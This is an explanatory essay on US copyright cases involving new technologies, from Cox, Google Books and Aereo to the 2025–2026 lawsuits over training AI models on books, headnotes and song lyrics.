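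The interviews are better evidence of how the record companies behaved than of how much investment the ruling deterred. The interviewees were anonymous and recalling events from about ten years earlier, and some had run companies that the record industry had sued. Investors were also abandoning internet companies of every kind after the stock market fell in 2000. MP3.com's shares had already fallen almost 90% from their 12-month high before Rakoff announced the damages, though his earlier ruling on liability must have contributed. Investors did have at least one direct reason to fear investing in music, because by 2002 copyright owners had sued Hummer Winblad in the Napster litigation.

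Radio broadcasters had also lost in court, but ASCAP wanted stations to stay open and sold them one licence for its whole collection. A digital music company needed separate agreements with five large record companies, several of which were planning their own services. The record companies had less reason than ASCAP to help a newcomer, and the judges would not set a royalty.

### A billion-dollar verdict reversed

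After the makers of file-sharing software closed, copyright owners turned to internet providers. In 2018, more than 50 record labels sued Cox Communications because some of its subscribers were swapping songs through BitTorrent, a later file-sharing system. A monitoring firm, MarkMonitor, had sent Cox 163,148 notices over two years about connections that it associated with infringement, according to Caselaw Logger's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The labels argued that Cox kept repeat infringers as customers for their subscription fees while cutting off people who did not pay their bills, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026).

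A federal jury in Virginia found Cox liable on both theories of secondary liability and awarded $1 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the federal appeals court for that region rejected vicarious liability because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did online, so it did not profit directly from their infringement. The court upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept supplying internet access to people it knew would use it to infringe, but it ordered a new trial on the amount of damages. Cox said the retrial could have cost it as much as $1.5 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026).

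On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, noted that Congress usually says so when it wants to make one party liable for another's acts. He therefore limited liability for others' infringement to two grounds, inducing it, under the rule in *Grokster*, and selling a service tailored to it, under the rule in *Sony*. Neither ground applied, because Cox had not promoted piracy and internet access has many lawful uses.

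The labels objected that this would make part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 pointless. The Act shields online services from liability for their users' infringement if, among other things, they have a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers. An earlier ruling had denied Cox that shield because its policy was inadequate. The labels argued that a provider with no duty to cut anyone off would not need the shield. Thomas replied that the Act provides a defence and does not itself make anyone liable.

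Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent but would have kept other theories of liability open. She also thought internet providers would now have little reason to comply with the 1998 Act, since they no longer faced a realistic risk of liability. That point seems strong, because Congress presumably believed in 1998 that providers faced a risk of liability from which the Act would protect them.

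Few technologies are as entrenched as internet access, yet a jury and an appeals court both held Cox liable. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox because Cox lacked intent, so a small provider with the same record would have won too.

Napster would probably still lose today, even though *Cox* removes one of the two grounds on which it lost in 2001. To win on contributory liability, the record companies would now have to prove inducement, and they might well succeed, given a company document that described Napster as "pushing demand" for pirated music. The other ground, vicarious liability, survives because the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the *Cox* case.

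### Users' prompts and the developer's own copies

Suppose a customer asks an AI company's image generator for a picture of a well-known cartoon character and gets a close copy. If the customer is the infringer, *Cox* makes it hard for the character's owner to hold the company liable as a contributor. A general image generator has many lawful uses, so the owner would have to show that the company encouraged the copying. Evidence like that in *Grokster* might include advertisements featuring the character or internal messages about attracting customers who want it.

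Vicarious liability is a greater risk for AI companies than it was for Cox. A company that runs its model on its own servers can see the prompts, block some outputs and close accounts, much as Napster could search its index. The copyright owner would still have to prove a direct profit. A flat subscription fee would help the company, as it helped Cox, unless the owner could show that infringing pictures drew customers. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download are more like Grokster, because they can no longer supervise what users do. An owner might also argue that the company itself makes the picture, since its computers produce it. If a court agreed, *Cox* would not apply.

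Neither *Sony* nor *Cox* protects a developer that copies books or songs to train its model, because a company is liable for its own infringement even if it did not intend to infringe. MP3.com is a closer precedent for such a developer than Napster, although some have called Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books AI's Napster moment. MP3.com made the copies itself and had to defend them as fair use. That defense failed because the copies gave listeners the same music as the CDs, so a developer needs to persuade a court that training a model is a different use from reading the book.

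## Search engines, Google Books and recording on remote servers

MP3.com lost in 2000 after copying whole albums onto its own servers, but a search engine that copied whole photographs won three years later. Arriba Soft's software copied pictures from the web and turned them into thumbnails, small low-resolution versions that it showed in its search results. It did this to 35 pictures by a professional photographer, Leslie Kelly, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corp*. Kelly sued, and the Ninth Circuit held in *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (2003) that the thumbnails were fair use. Kelly had made the photographs for people to look at, while Arriba used its copies to help people find pictures, and the thumbnails were too coarse to replace the originals.

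When a user clicked a thumbnail, Arriba's page showed the full-size picture, loaded from Kelly's own website. In February 2002 the same court held that this infringed Kelly's copyright. It withdrew that opinion the next year because the parties had not properly raised the issue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Fair Use" on the Internet*.

Perfect 10, which sold pictures of nude models to subscribers, had a better argument about harm when it sued Google over thumbnails. It also licensed reduced-size pictures for mobile phones, according to Yale Law Tech's *Summary of Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2011), so a free thumbnail might replace a sale. A trial judge issued a preliminary injunction against Google, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in 2007 because Perfect 10 had shown only hypothetical harm, as vLex's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Ruling In Perfect 10 v. Google Case*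 explains. Nobody had established that people were saving Google's thumbnails to their phones instead of buying the licensed ones.

In *Texaco*, the publishers' working market for photocopying licences was enough to show market harm. Perfect 10 also had a market, but the Ninth Circuit wanted evidence that Google was taking customers from it. The judges were more demanding partly because they thought the search engine was very useful to the public. Usefulness to the public is not quite the same as popularity, but the argument would have been harder to make for a little-used search engine.

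### Google scans the libraries

In 2004 Google began scanning the collections of large research libraries without asking the copyright owners. By 2015 it had scanned more than 20 million books, most of them non-fiction and out of print, according to *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Google made an image of each page, extracted the text with software and indexed every word. It also let each library download the scans of its own books, and the libraries downloaded at least 2.7 million copies.

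A reader who wants books about Einstein's theories can type "Einstein" into Google Books. The site lists the scanned books that contain the word and counts how often it appears in each. It then shows up to three *snippets* from a book, each about an eighth of a page. In the court's example, the reader learns from the snippets that Einstein is the name of the author's cat and can skip that book.

The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, and several authors sued Google in September 2005 on behalf of authors generally. After years of negotiation, the two sides proposed a settlement under which Google would pay copyright owners and could show readers far more of each book. The settlement resembled ASCAP's blanket licence, but ASCAP's members had chosen to join, while the settlement would have bound authors who had taken no part in the case unless they opted out. On March 22, 2011, Judge Denny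 Chin rejected it as unfair to the authors the named plaintiffs represented.

The lawsuit resumed, and in 2013 Chin ruled that Google's existing service was fair use. The authors therefore received no payment, and readers got snippets instead of long passages. A negotiated licence might have left both groups better off, but it would have given Google a right to out-of-print books that competitors could not easily have obtained.

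### Why Google won

Before the authors' appeal was decided, the Second Circuit ruled on a related project. Thirteen universities announced HathiTrust in 2008 to pool the scans that Google made for them. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*, it had about 80 member institutions and held more than 10 million works. A search on HathiTrust told users whether a book contained a word but showed them none of the text. In June 2014 the court unanimously held that the search was fair use, as was giving full access to people whose disabilities prevented them from reading print. The Association of Research Libraries (2014) reported that the court sent back a claim over preservation copies because it was unclear whether the plaintiffs were entitled to bring it.

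Unlike HathiTrust, Google showed snippets and was a business. Judge Pierre Leval, who had ruled against Texaco in 1992, wrote the Google opinion. Texaco's scientist could read his copies, but Google's users could not read the scanned books. Leval held that searching the text gave people information *about* books, a highly transformative purpose. Google had to copy every word for this, because a partial index could not reliably show whether a book contained a term.

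He therefore gave more weight to what the public could see than to what Google had copied. Google had restricted the snippets in several ways:

- A search for a given term always showed the same three snippets at most, and never more than one from a page, so repeating it revealed nothing new.
- Google permanently withheld one snippet on each page and one whole page in ten, about 22 percent of a book.
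- It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where a few lines might be all that a reader wanted.
- It removed any book from snippet view if the copyright owner asked.

The authors' lawyers tested these limits by paying researchers to run searches over several weeks. The researchers never recovered as much as 16 percent of a book, and the pieces were mostly scattered. Leval thought buying the book would be cheaper than paying someone to collect the pieces. He accepted that snippets would cause authors to lose some sales, but found no significant harm. For example, a student who needed the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio might find it in a snippet and not buy the biography, but copyright does not protect a historical fact.

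The authors suing Google also pointed to licences that publishers could sell for digital copies, including through the Copyright Clearance Center. Leval answered that those licences let people read substantial parts of a work, and Google Books did not. His answer limits the argument that defeated Texaco, because an owner cannot turn a use into infringement by offering to sell a licence for it unless copyright already gives the owner control over that kind of use.

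Security was a more serious issue. Leval agreed that a company could lose its fair use defence if it stored copies so carelessly that hackers might release the books. But Google kept the scans on computers cut off from the public internet and protected them as it did its own confidential information. The authors' expert praised the system, and the authors could not identify any thefts from it.

Leval repeatedly limited his ruling to the service as Google then ran it. He wrote that letting users extract a continuous 16 percent of a book would have raised a very different question, and that the authors would have had a strong claim if Google had made the full text public. AI developers now rely on the case to defend training copies that the public never sees, but its reasoning helps them less if their models reproduce long passages.

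The Google Books result fits only part of Jane Ginsburg's proposal that courts favour copyright owners who want payment over those who want to stop a technology. A brief supporting the authors, on the legal database Justia, asked for damages, royalties and better security, and said that Google need not destroy its index. Google still won, because the court found little harm to the authors. Leval did not count Google's users or suggest that its investment in the scans entitled it to keep them.

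### Copies that people could use instead

TVEyes's service began much like Google Books. It recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels and let clients search what people had said on them. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.*, clients paid $500 a month and could watch, save and share clips of up to ten minutes. Fox News sued, and the Second Circuit ruled against the clips in *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.* (2018), although a trial judge had found some of the service's functions fair.

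The judges accepted that TVEyes was somewhat transformative, because it helped clients find the few minutes they wanted among thousands of hours of television. But most news items are short, so a ten-minute clip usually contained everything a client wanted to see. TVEyes gave clients virtually all the Fox material they wanted and deprived Fox of revenue, according to Justia's *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.* (2018). Its subscription fees showed that people would pay for such clips. Justice Blackmun had made a similar argument in his dissent in the Betamax case.

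According to *TVEyes Television Watch Service Not Protected by Fair Use* (Esquenet, Eichner and Kilaru, 2018), the court distinguished TVEyes from Google's service by the harm that TVEyes caused Fox. It did not abandon the Google decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear TVEyes' appeal.

The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, lost for a similar reason. It scanned printed books and lent the scans free over the internet. Under controlled digital lending, a library with two printed copies of a novel may lend no more than two copies at once, counting paper and digital together, and software stops borrowers from copying the file. Four large publishers sued in 2020 over 127 books, according to Stanford's *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024).

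The Second Circuit ruled against the Internet Archive in September 2024, finding that all four fair use factors favoured the publishers, as Boston College's *Appeals Court Rules in Internet Archive Controlled Digital Lending Case* reports. Both the Archive and Google had scanned whole library books. But the Archive's borrowers, unlike Google's users, could read a book from beginning to end, and publishers already licensed e-books to libraries for that purpose.

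Non-profit status seemed to help defendants in the photocopying cases, but in the book-scanning cases Google won and the Internet Archive, a non-profit, lost. Non-profit status probably still helps when the harm is doubtful, but it did not protect a service that gave people free copies of books publishers were selling.

### Cablevision's recorder

In March 2006 Cablevision, a cable television company, announced a digital video recorder that would store programmes on its own servers instead of in a box in the customer's home. If 10,000 subscribers recorded the same film, the servers would make 10,000 copies and send each copy only to the home of the subscriber who had recorded it. Storing a single copy for everyone would have been cheaper, but the separate copies gave Cablevision a legal argument.

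Television networks and film studios sued Cablevision in May 2006. To speed up the case, they agreed not to claim secondary liability and Cablevision agreed not to claim fair use, according to *Video News Aggregator Loses Fair Use Defense*, on Eric Goldman's blog. The court therefore had to decide only whether Cablevision itself copied or publicly performed the programmes. Judge Chin ruled against the company in 2007, but the Second Circuit reversed his decision in August 2008.

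The Second Circuit rejected the owners' three objections. Cablevision briefly held incoming programmes in computer memory, but the court thought the data stayed there too short a time to count as a copy. It held that the customer made the longer-lasting copy on the hard disk by pressing the button. It also held that playback was not a *public* performance, because Cablevision sent each recording only to the subscriber who had made it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2009, and cable and streaming companies now commonly offer remote recording.

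Goldman, in *"DVR as a Service" Isn't Copyright Infringement*, welcomed the end of an odd distinction between recorders people buy as devices and recorders they rent as a service. But he thought the court had to override a lot of adverse precedent, and he doubted whether other courts would follow it. If a copyright owner claimed that an AI company, and not the user, had made an infringing picture, the company could cite the court's holding about who makes a copy.

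### Aereo's antennas

Aereo designed its service around the Cablevision ruling and chose New York, where that ruling was binding. It kept thousands of antennas, each the size of a dime, in a warehouse. When a subscriber chose a programme that was on the air, Aereo assigned them an antenna, tuned it to the station and began saving a personal copy, which it started streaming to them over the internet a few seconds later. Two people watching the same programme used two antennas and two copies. Aereo charged a monthly fee but paid the broadcasters nothing.

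The broadcasters sought a preliminary injunction and lost in both lower courts. Chin, who by then sat on the Second Circuit, dissented. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in June 2014, according to SCOTUSblog's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014). WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, reproduces the opinions.

Aereo argued that it only supplied equipment and that its subscribers performed the programmes when they chose to watch. Cable companies had won with much the same argument in *Fortnightly* and *Teleprompter*, before Congress overturned those rulings in 1976. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, reasoned that Congress had meant to cover companies that did what cable systems did, and that Aereo was overwhelmingly like a cable system. He acknowledged that a cable system transmitted all the time, while Aereo's equipment did nothing until somebody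 clicked. But he thought that clicking on a website was equivalent to turning the knob on an old television set, and that neither the viewer nor the broadcaster would notice the difference.

Breyer also rejected the argument that each stream was private. He reasoned that someone who emails the same message separately to ten friends has still communicated it to all of them. He added that if individual copies made a transmission private, cable companies could install similar equipment and stop paying for programmes.

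Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, would have kept the rule that a company is directly liable only for its own deliberate act of copying or performing a particular work. A video-on-demand service such as Netflix meets that test because it selects the films it offers, but a copy shop does not, because its customers decide what to copy. Scalia compared Aereo to "a copy shop that provides its patrons with a library card". He shared the majority's feeling that Aereo's conduct should not be allowed, and noted that the company might still be secondarily liable or liable for making copies. He thought Congress should close the loophole if those claims failed.

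Scalia also showed how unclear the majority's test was. If a company had to offer live television to resemble a cable system, Aereo could avoid liability by making subscribers wait until a programme had finished, such as until eight o'clock for a one-hour programme that began at seven. He called the standard "looks-like-cable-TV" and predicted years of confusion.

Breyer's majority opinion was more convincing about Aereo itself, since the 1976 Act covers transmission by any device or process and Congress had plainly meant cable companies to pay. Scalia's dissent was stronger on the ruling's effect on other companies, because a company designing a new service could not tell from the majority opinion how closely it could resemble cable before the same rule applied.

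### The attempt to spare cloud storage

Technology companies had warned that a ruling against Aereo would endanger cloud computing, in which people store files and run programs on a company's remote servers. If sending a user's own file back counted as a public performance, a firm that stored customers' music might be liable each time a customer played a song.

In Aereo, Breyer tried to keep the Court's ruling from threatening cloud services. He distinguished sending people works they already own or possess from sending works to paying members of the public. A parking attendant returns cars to their owners, he wrote, but a dealer provides cars to the public. He said the Court had not considered services whose customers pay mainly for something other than the transmission of works, such as storage, and he left remote recorders for a later case. He added that fair use could prevent unsuitable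 results and that companies could ask Congress for help. Scalia doubted that such a vague test could protect these services.

The car example also suggests why Cablevision won and Aereo lost, although both used separate copies for each customer. Cablevision already paid to carry the channels that its subscribers recorded. Aereo had no licence and used its antennas to sell programming that cable companies had to pay to carry. The Second Circuit did not rely on Cablevision's payments in 2008, but they make the two outcomes easier to reconcile than the technical design of the systems does.

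After the ruling, Aereo suspended its service and asked to be treated as a cable system so that it could use the compulsory licence Congress created in 1976. The Copyright Office and a trial judge both rejected the argument, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy in November 2014. Aereo was liable because it resembled a cable company, but it could not get a cable company's licence and so could not continue by paying a fee set by law.

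Aereo opened only in 2012, so its failure is not a good test of how courts treat an entrenched technology. People can still watch live broadcast channels online through licensed services.

### What Cablevision's win was worth to investors

Investors had reason to care about these cases because they could be sued themselves. Napster's backers settled the record companies' claims against them in 2006 and 2007 for more than $100 million in total, by one estimate. The Cablevision ruling reduced the legal risk for companies that stored customers' files.

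Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, tried to measure the effect in *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (2011). The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, commissioned the study. Its members included Google, Microsoft and Red Hat, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011). Opponents of two anti-piracy bills then included the study in Protect Innovation's *The Economics of SOPA and PROTECT IP*, a collection of lobbying material. A later version, Lerner and Rafert's *Lost in the Clouds* (2015), also received funding from Harvard and a research network in Toulouse.

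The later paper used data on venture capital investments in 243 cloud companies to compare the United States with the European Union, where the ruling did not apply, from 2006 to 2010. Its main measure, cloud companies' share of all venture investment in information technology, rose about 2.6 percentage points more in the United States than in Europe after the ruling. Lerner and Rafert translated this difference into roughly $730 million of extra American investment over two and a half years. When they used dollar amounts instead of shares, the estimate rose to between $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion.

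The unadjusted figures are a reason for caution about the paper's estimates. American cloud companies received an average of $131.0 million a quarter before the ruling and $184.7 million afterwards. Over ten quarters, the whole increase was about $540 million, less than the paper's lowest estimate of the amount the ruling caused. The estimates therefore imply that investment would have fallen without the ruling. That is possible, because the financial crisis came just after it, but Europe is a weak guide to what would have happened. European cloud companies received only $7 million to $9 million a quarter, so a few deals could change the comparison. European investment grew by 27 percent and American investment by 41 percent. If American investment had grown at the European rate, it would have been only about $180 million lower over the ten quarters.

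Other results make it more likely that the ruling had some effect. Lerner and Rafert found a significant increase in investment for companies that rent out storage and computing power, where customers might keep copyrighted files, but not for those that sell ready-made software. Investment also rose more in the three states where the ruling was binding. Shares in 25 listed companies with cloud businesses gained 1.2 to 1.4 percent more than expected over the two days around the decision.

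The paper found an opposite effect in France, where a Paris court ruled against Wizzgo, an online television recorder, in 2008 and the company stopped operating. It estimated that French cloud companies lost about $16 million of investment over the next two years compared with the rest of Europe. Their venture capital still rose, from nothing in the three years before the ruling to an average of $450,000 a quarter after it.

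## AI training in American courts

Google copied whole books but won its case because it showed the public only snippets. Companies that train AI models also copy whole works and rely heavily on that ruling, but a chatbot can write a story or a news summary that competes with what its maker copied. American courts have decided whether training is fair use in three cases. In June 2025 two federal trial judges in San Francisco ruled that training on books was fair use, although one of them rejected the defence for pirated copies that the company had kept. In September 2026 an appeals court rejected the defence for a legal search engine. Lachlan Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still called the question unsettled that November. Copyright owners filed eight more AI suits that month, Keyerra Harfield (2026) reported in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November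 2026*.

### What a developer copies

Training a language model takes hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words, according to the brief OpenAI (2026) filed against a group of authors in September. The developer gathers text from the internet, removes duplicates, turns the words into numbers and cuts the result into excerpts. The model receives the beginning of an excerpt, such as "drink red wine with", and assigns a probability to each possible next word, perhaps 35 percent to "chicken" and 20 percent to "beef". The training software compares this prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers the model uses to calculate its predictions. It repeats this process millions of times.

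A developer copies a book when it downloads or scans it, makes more copies when it processes and stores the text, and makes temporary ones during training. The finished model does not store the books as files, but it may have memorised some passages well enough to reproduce them word for word for a customer. A copyright owner can sue over any of these copies, so a developer may win on one and lose on another.

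### Westlaw's headnotes

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write *headnotes*, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to compete with Westlaw by building a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. Ross had about ten million opinions, which are not under copyright, but it had no examples to show its software which passages answered a question well. Thomson Reuters said that it had refused Ross a licence, according to *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, a summary of the appeal by the law firm Stevens & Lee.

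Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write the examples. According to Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, LegalEase produced about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. Its writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. If a headnote stated that a landlord must give notice before entering a flat, the memo would ask whether a landlord must give notice, and its "great" answer would usually be the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

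Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in the District of Delaware in 2020 (*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc.*). Ross's own expert found that the questions corresponding to 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the headnotes and differed significantly from the judicial opinions. Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge hearing the case in the trial court, checked those headnotes and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 had been copied. In 2023 he had wanted a jury to decide whether the copying was fair use, but in February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters.

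The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, affirmed his ruling on September 29, 2026. It was the first American appeals court to decide an AI training case, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026). Ross argued that it had used the headnotes for a new purpose because its customers never saw them. Judge Montgomery-Reeves accepted that this might be a slight difference, but she looked at the purpose of the training. Westlaw used headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same. Ross could also have written its questions from the opinions it already had, and she wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

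The headnotes were largely factual, which slightly favoured Ross. Ross copied only 2,243 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but this did not help it because the judges treated each headnote as a complete work. Market harm favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross had set out to replace Westlaw. Ross advertised against Westlaw and charged similar prices, and some law firms switched to it.

Montgomery-Reeves stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI, since it only returned passages from existing opinions, and she called the dispute an ordinary copyright case. Kevin Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) takes the copyright owners' view that her reasoning also applies to generative AI. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, a writers' group that favours broad access to knowledge, argues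 that the judges misapplied *merger*, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. That rule could matter a great deal for headnotes, because there are few accurate ways to state a point of law in a sentence or two.

The idea of a shared purpose probably threatens AI companies more in suits by newspapers than in suits by novelists. Many people read a newspaper to find out what happened, and they can ask a chatbot that too. People read a novel for the experience of reading it, and few ask a chatbot a question for that reason.

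Ross shut down in 2021, before either ruling, citing the cost of the lawsuit. Bibas decided about four years later that it had infringed. Lawyers still had AI research tools, because Thomson Reuters had itself used the headnotes to train an AI-powered search function for Westlaw.

### Anthropic's pirated and purchased books

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, mostly from online collections known as shadow libraries. It later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided on June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup considered the training, the scanning and the pirated library separately.

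Alsup held that training was fair use. He compared the model to a reader who studies books in order to write something different, and called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". The authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books, and he said such a claim would have made it a different case. They did argue that Claude would produce a flood of competing works. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competing works, and that copyright does not protect authors from such competition.

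Scanning the purchased books was fair use because Anthropic replaced each paper copy with a digital one that was easier to store and search, and did not share the scans with outsiders.

Alsup ruled that Anthropic's pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic had meant to keep the copies permanently, including books it had decided not to train on, and he saw this as a separate use with no transformative purpose. He doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought. Buying the book later would not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages. He sent the claim over the pirated copies to trial, but Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before the trial began.

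If other courts follow Alsup, a developer can train on a book after buying one copy, and if that copy is second-hand, the author receives nothing from the sale. A company that obtained its books lawfully would then owe authors little or nothing for training on them. Anthropic's large payment was for how it obtained its books.

### Meta's win and Judge Chhabria's warning

Two days later, in the same courthouse, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta had considered spending as much as $100 million on licences before it turned to shadow libraries.

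Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but he thought Alsup had brushed aside the effect on the market. He distinguished training from teaching children with books, because a model lets one person produce countless competing books. He expected this kind of harm, market dilution, to defeat fair use in many cases. A person who buys a romance novel written by a model instead of a human author has substituted one for the other, even if the model copied no sentences.

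Chhabria still ruled for Meta, because the authors had put most of their effort into arguments other than dilution. They argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but Meta's expert could not get it to produce more than about 50 words from any book. They also claimed lost licence fees, which Chhabria rejected as circular. They barely raised dilution and offered no real evidence of it, while Meta's expert had found no effect of Llama on their sales. Chhabria wrote that his ruling meant only that these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments, not that Meta's training was lawful. The ruling bound nobody else, because the authors had not sued as a class.

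The judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria thought that a court should judge the downloading by its ultimate purpose, which was training. Alsup had treated Anthropic's permanent library as a separate use. The facts of the two cases differed somewhat, since Alsup gave weight to Anthropic's plan to keep books it would never train on, but Chhabria's approach is much more favorable to a developer that used a shadow library.

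### The OpenAI cases

The largest pending dispute is before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild and a group of novelists sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined these suits with similar ones, a dozen in all (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial.

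The authors' case concerns 212 books, most of them fiction, by writers such as John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and George R.R. Martin. The writers also want to represent other authors whose books OpenAI copied. The news publishers' cases concern 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Luis Rijo, 2026), and the publishers want damages for each article.

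According to *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?*, from the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, OpenAI has to defend itself against authors' claims over its downloading of pirated books, its training, and what ChatGPT writes. Alsup and Chhabria faced no claim that a model's answers infringed. Stein has allowed one to proceed, reasoning that even a summary of *A Game of Thrones* might infringe if it reproduced enough of the novel's plot, characters and setting.

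OpenAI admits that it used books from Library Genesis, a shadow library, to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It says it did not use Library Genesis for its later models in the case, though some of the authors' books were on other websites from which it took text. It argues, much as Chhabria reasoned, that the downloading was part of a single transformative use. Matthew Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, agrees that the downloading was not a separate use, but would let a court consider how OpenAI got the books when assessing market harm. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a copyright owners' group, argued in a brief for the plaintiffs that knowing use of pirated books should weigh heavily against fair use.

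OpenAI argued to Stein that courts had for decades used fair use to allow new copying technologies, including video recorders, search engines and book search, despite copyright owners' predictions of ruin. It acknowledged that TVEyes and the Internet Archive had lost, but said this was because both had given the public the copyrighted works themselves. OpenAI also pointed out that more than a billion people use its models. That may impress a judge weighing the technology's public benefit, but it is not evidence that training does not harm authors.

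The news publishers say that ChatGPT competes with their journalism. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a middle position, telling Stein that training the models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and repeating them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not. Since *Warhol*, courts have to judge each use separately. If Stein agreed with Wikimedia, OpenAI could keep its models but would have to change how ChatGPT answers questions about the news, or pay to continue.

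### Fifty-six briefs and the government's position

On November 6, 2026 Stein allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs. News and book publishers' associations, record companies, and actors' and screenwriters' unions supported the plaintiffs. Library associations, technology trade groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures supported the defendants. Authors Alliance, a writers' group, also sided with OpenAI. Sag formally supported neither side, but OpenAI included his brief when it published extracts from 20 filings that it described as backing fair use.

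One of those 20 came from the US Justice Department, whose support for fair use in training gives OpenAI government backing that Napster and Google Books did not have. A judge may find the government's view persuasive but does not have to follow it. Ross also relied on a Justice Department statement about AI while its appeal was pending. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, and Ross lost.

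By early December Stein had not ruled. He must follow the Second Circuit, whose precedents are somewhat awkward for both sides because it ruled for the copier in *Google Books* but for the owners in *Texaco*, *TVEyes* and the Internet Archive case. He does not have to follow the Third Circuit or the two California judges.

### Song lyrics

Music publishers may get a ruling on infringing output sooner than the novelists do. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics. In March 2026 they asked Judge Eumi Lee of the federal court in San Jose to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs by training Claude on them and by letting it reproduce them, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026).

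Lyrics are a hard case for a developer because they are about as short as the poems that Google had kept out of its snippets. In January 2025 Anthropic agreed to keep the filters that stop Claude from reproducing the publishers' lyrics. Two months later Lee refused the publishers an injunction against training, partly because they were asking her to recognise a licensing market before anyone had decided whether training needed a licence.

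In its reply to the publishers' motion, Anthropic argued that training was fair use and that users were responsible for any lyrics Claude produced (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). The argument about users resembles the one that won for Cablevision. Anthropic also said it had no particular need for these lyrics. The publishers replied that this admission defeated its defence, since a company that did not need a work had no good reason to copy it (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026).

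That reply exploits a weakness in the defendants' position. A developer wants to say that no single work matters much to its model, so that the harm to each owner looks small and a licence looks unnecessary. But it also has to justify copying the work, and the judges in *Ross* did not accept convenience as a reason. Developers usually answer that they need a huge body of text, though not any particular item in it. A court could accept this for text scattered across the web, but it is less convincing for a few large catalogues of lyrics whose owners can be found and asked for a licence.

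Lee heard argument on October 21, 2026 and seemed open to the idea that AI-produced "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were in dispute. She had not ruled on fair use by early December. On November 4 a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive over more than 20,000 other songs but let the publishers amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

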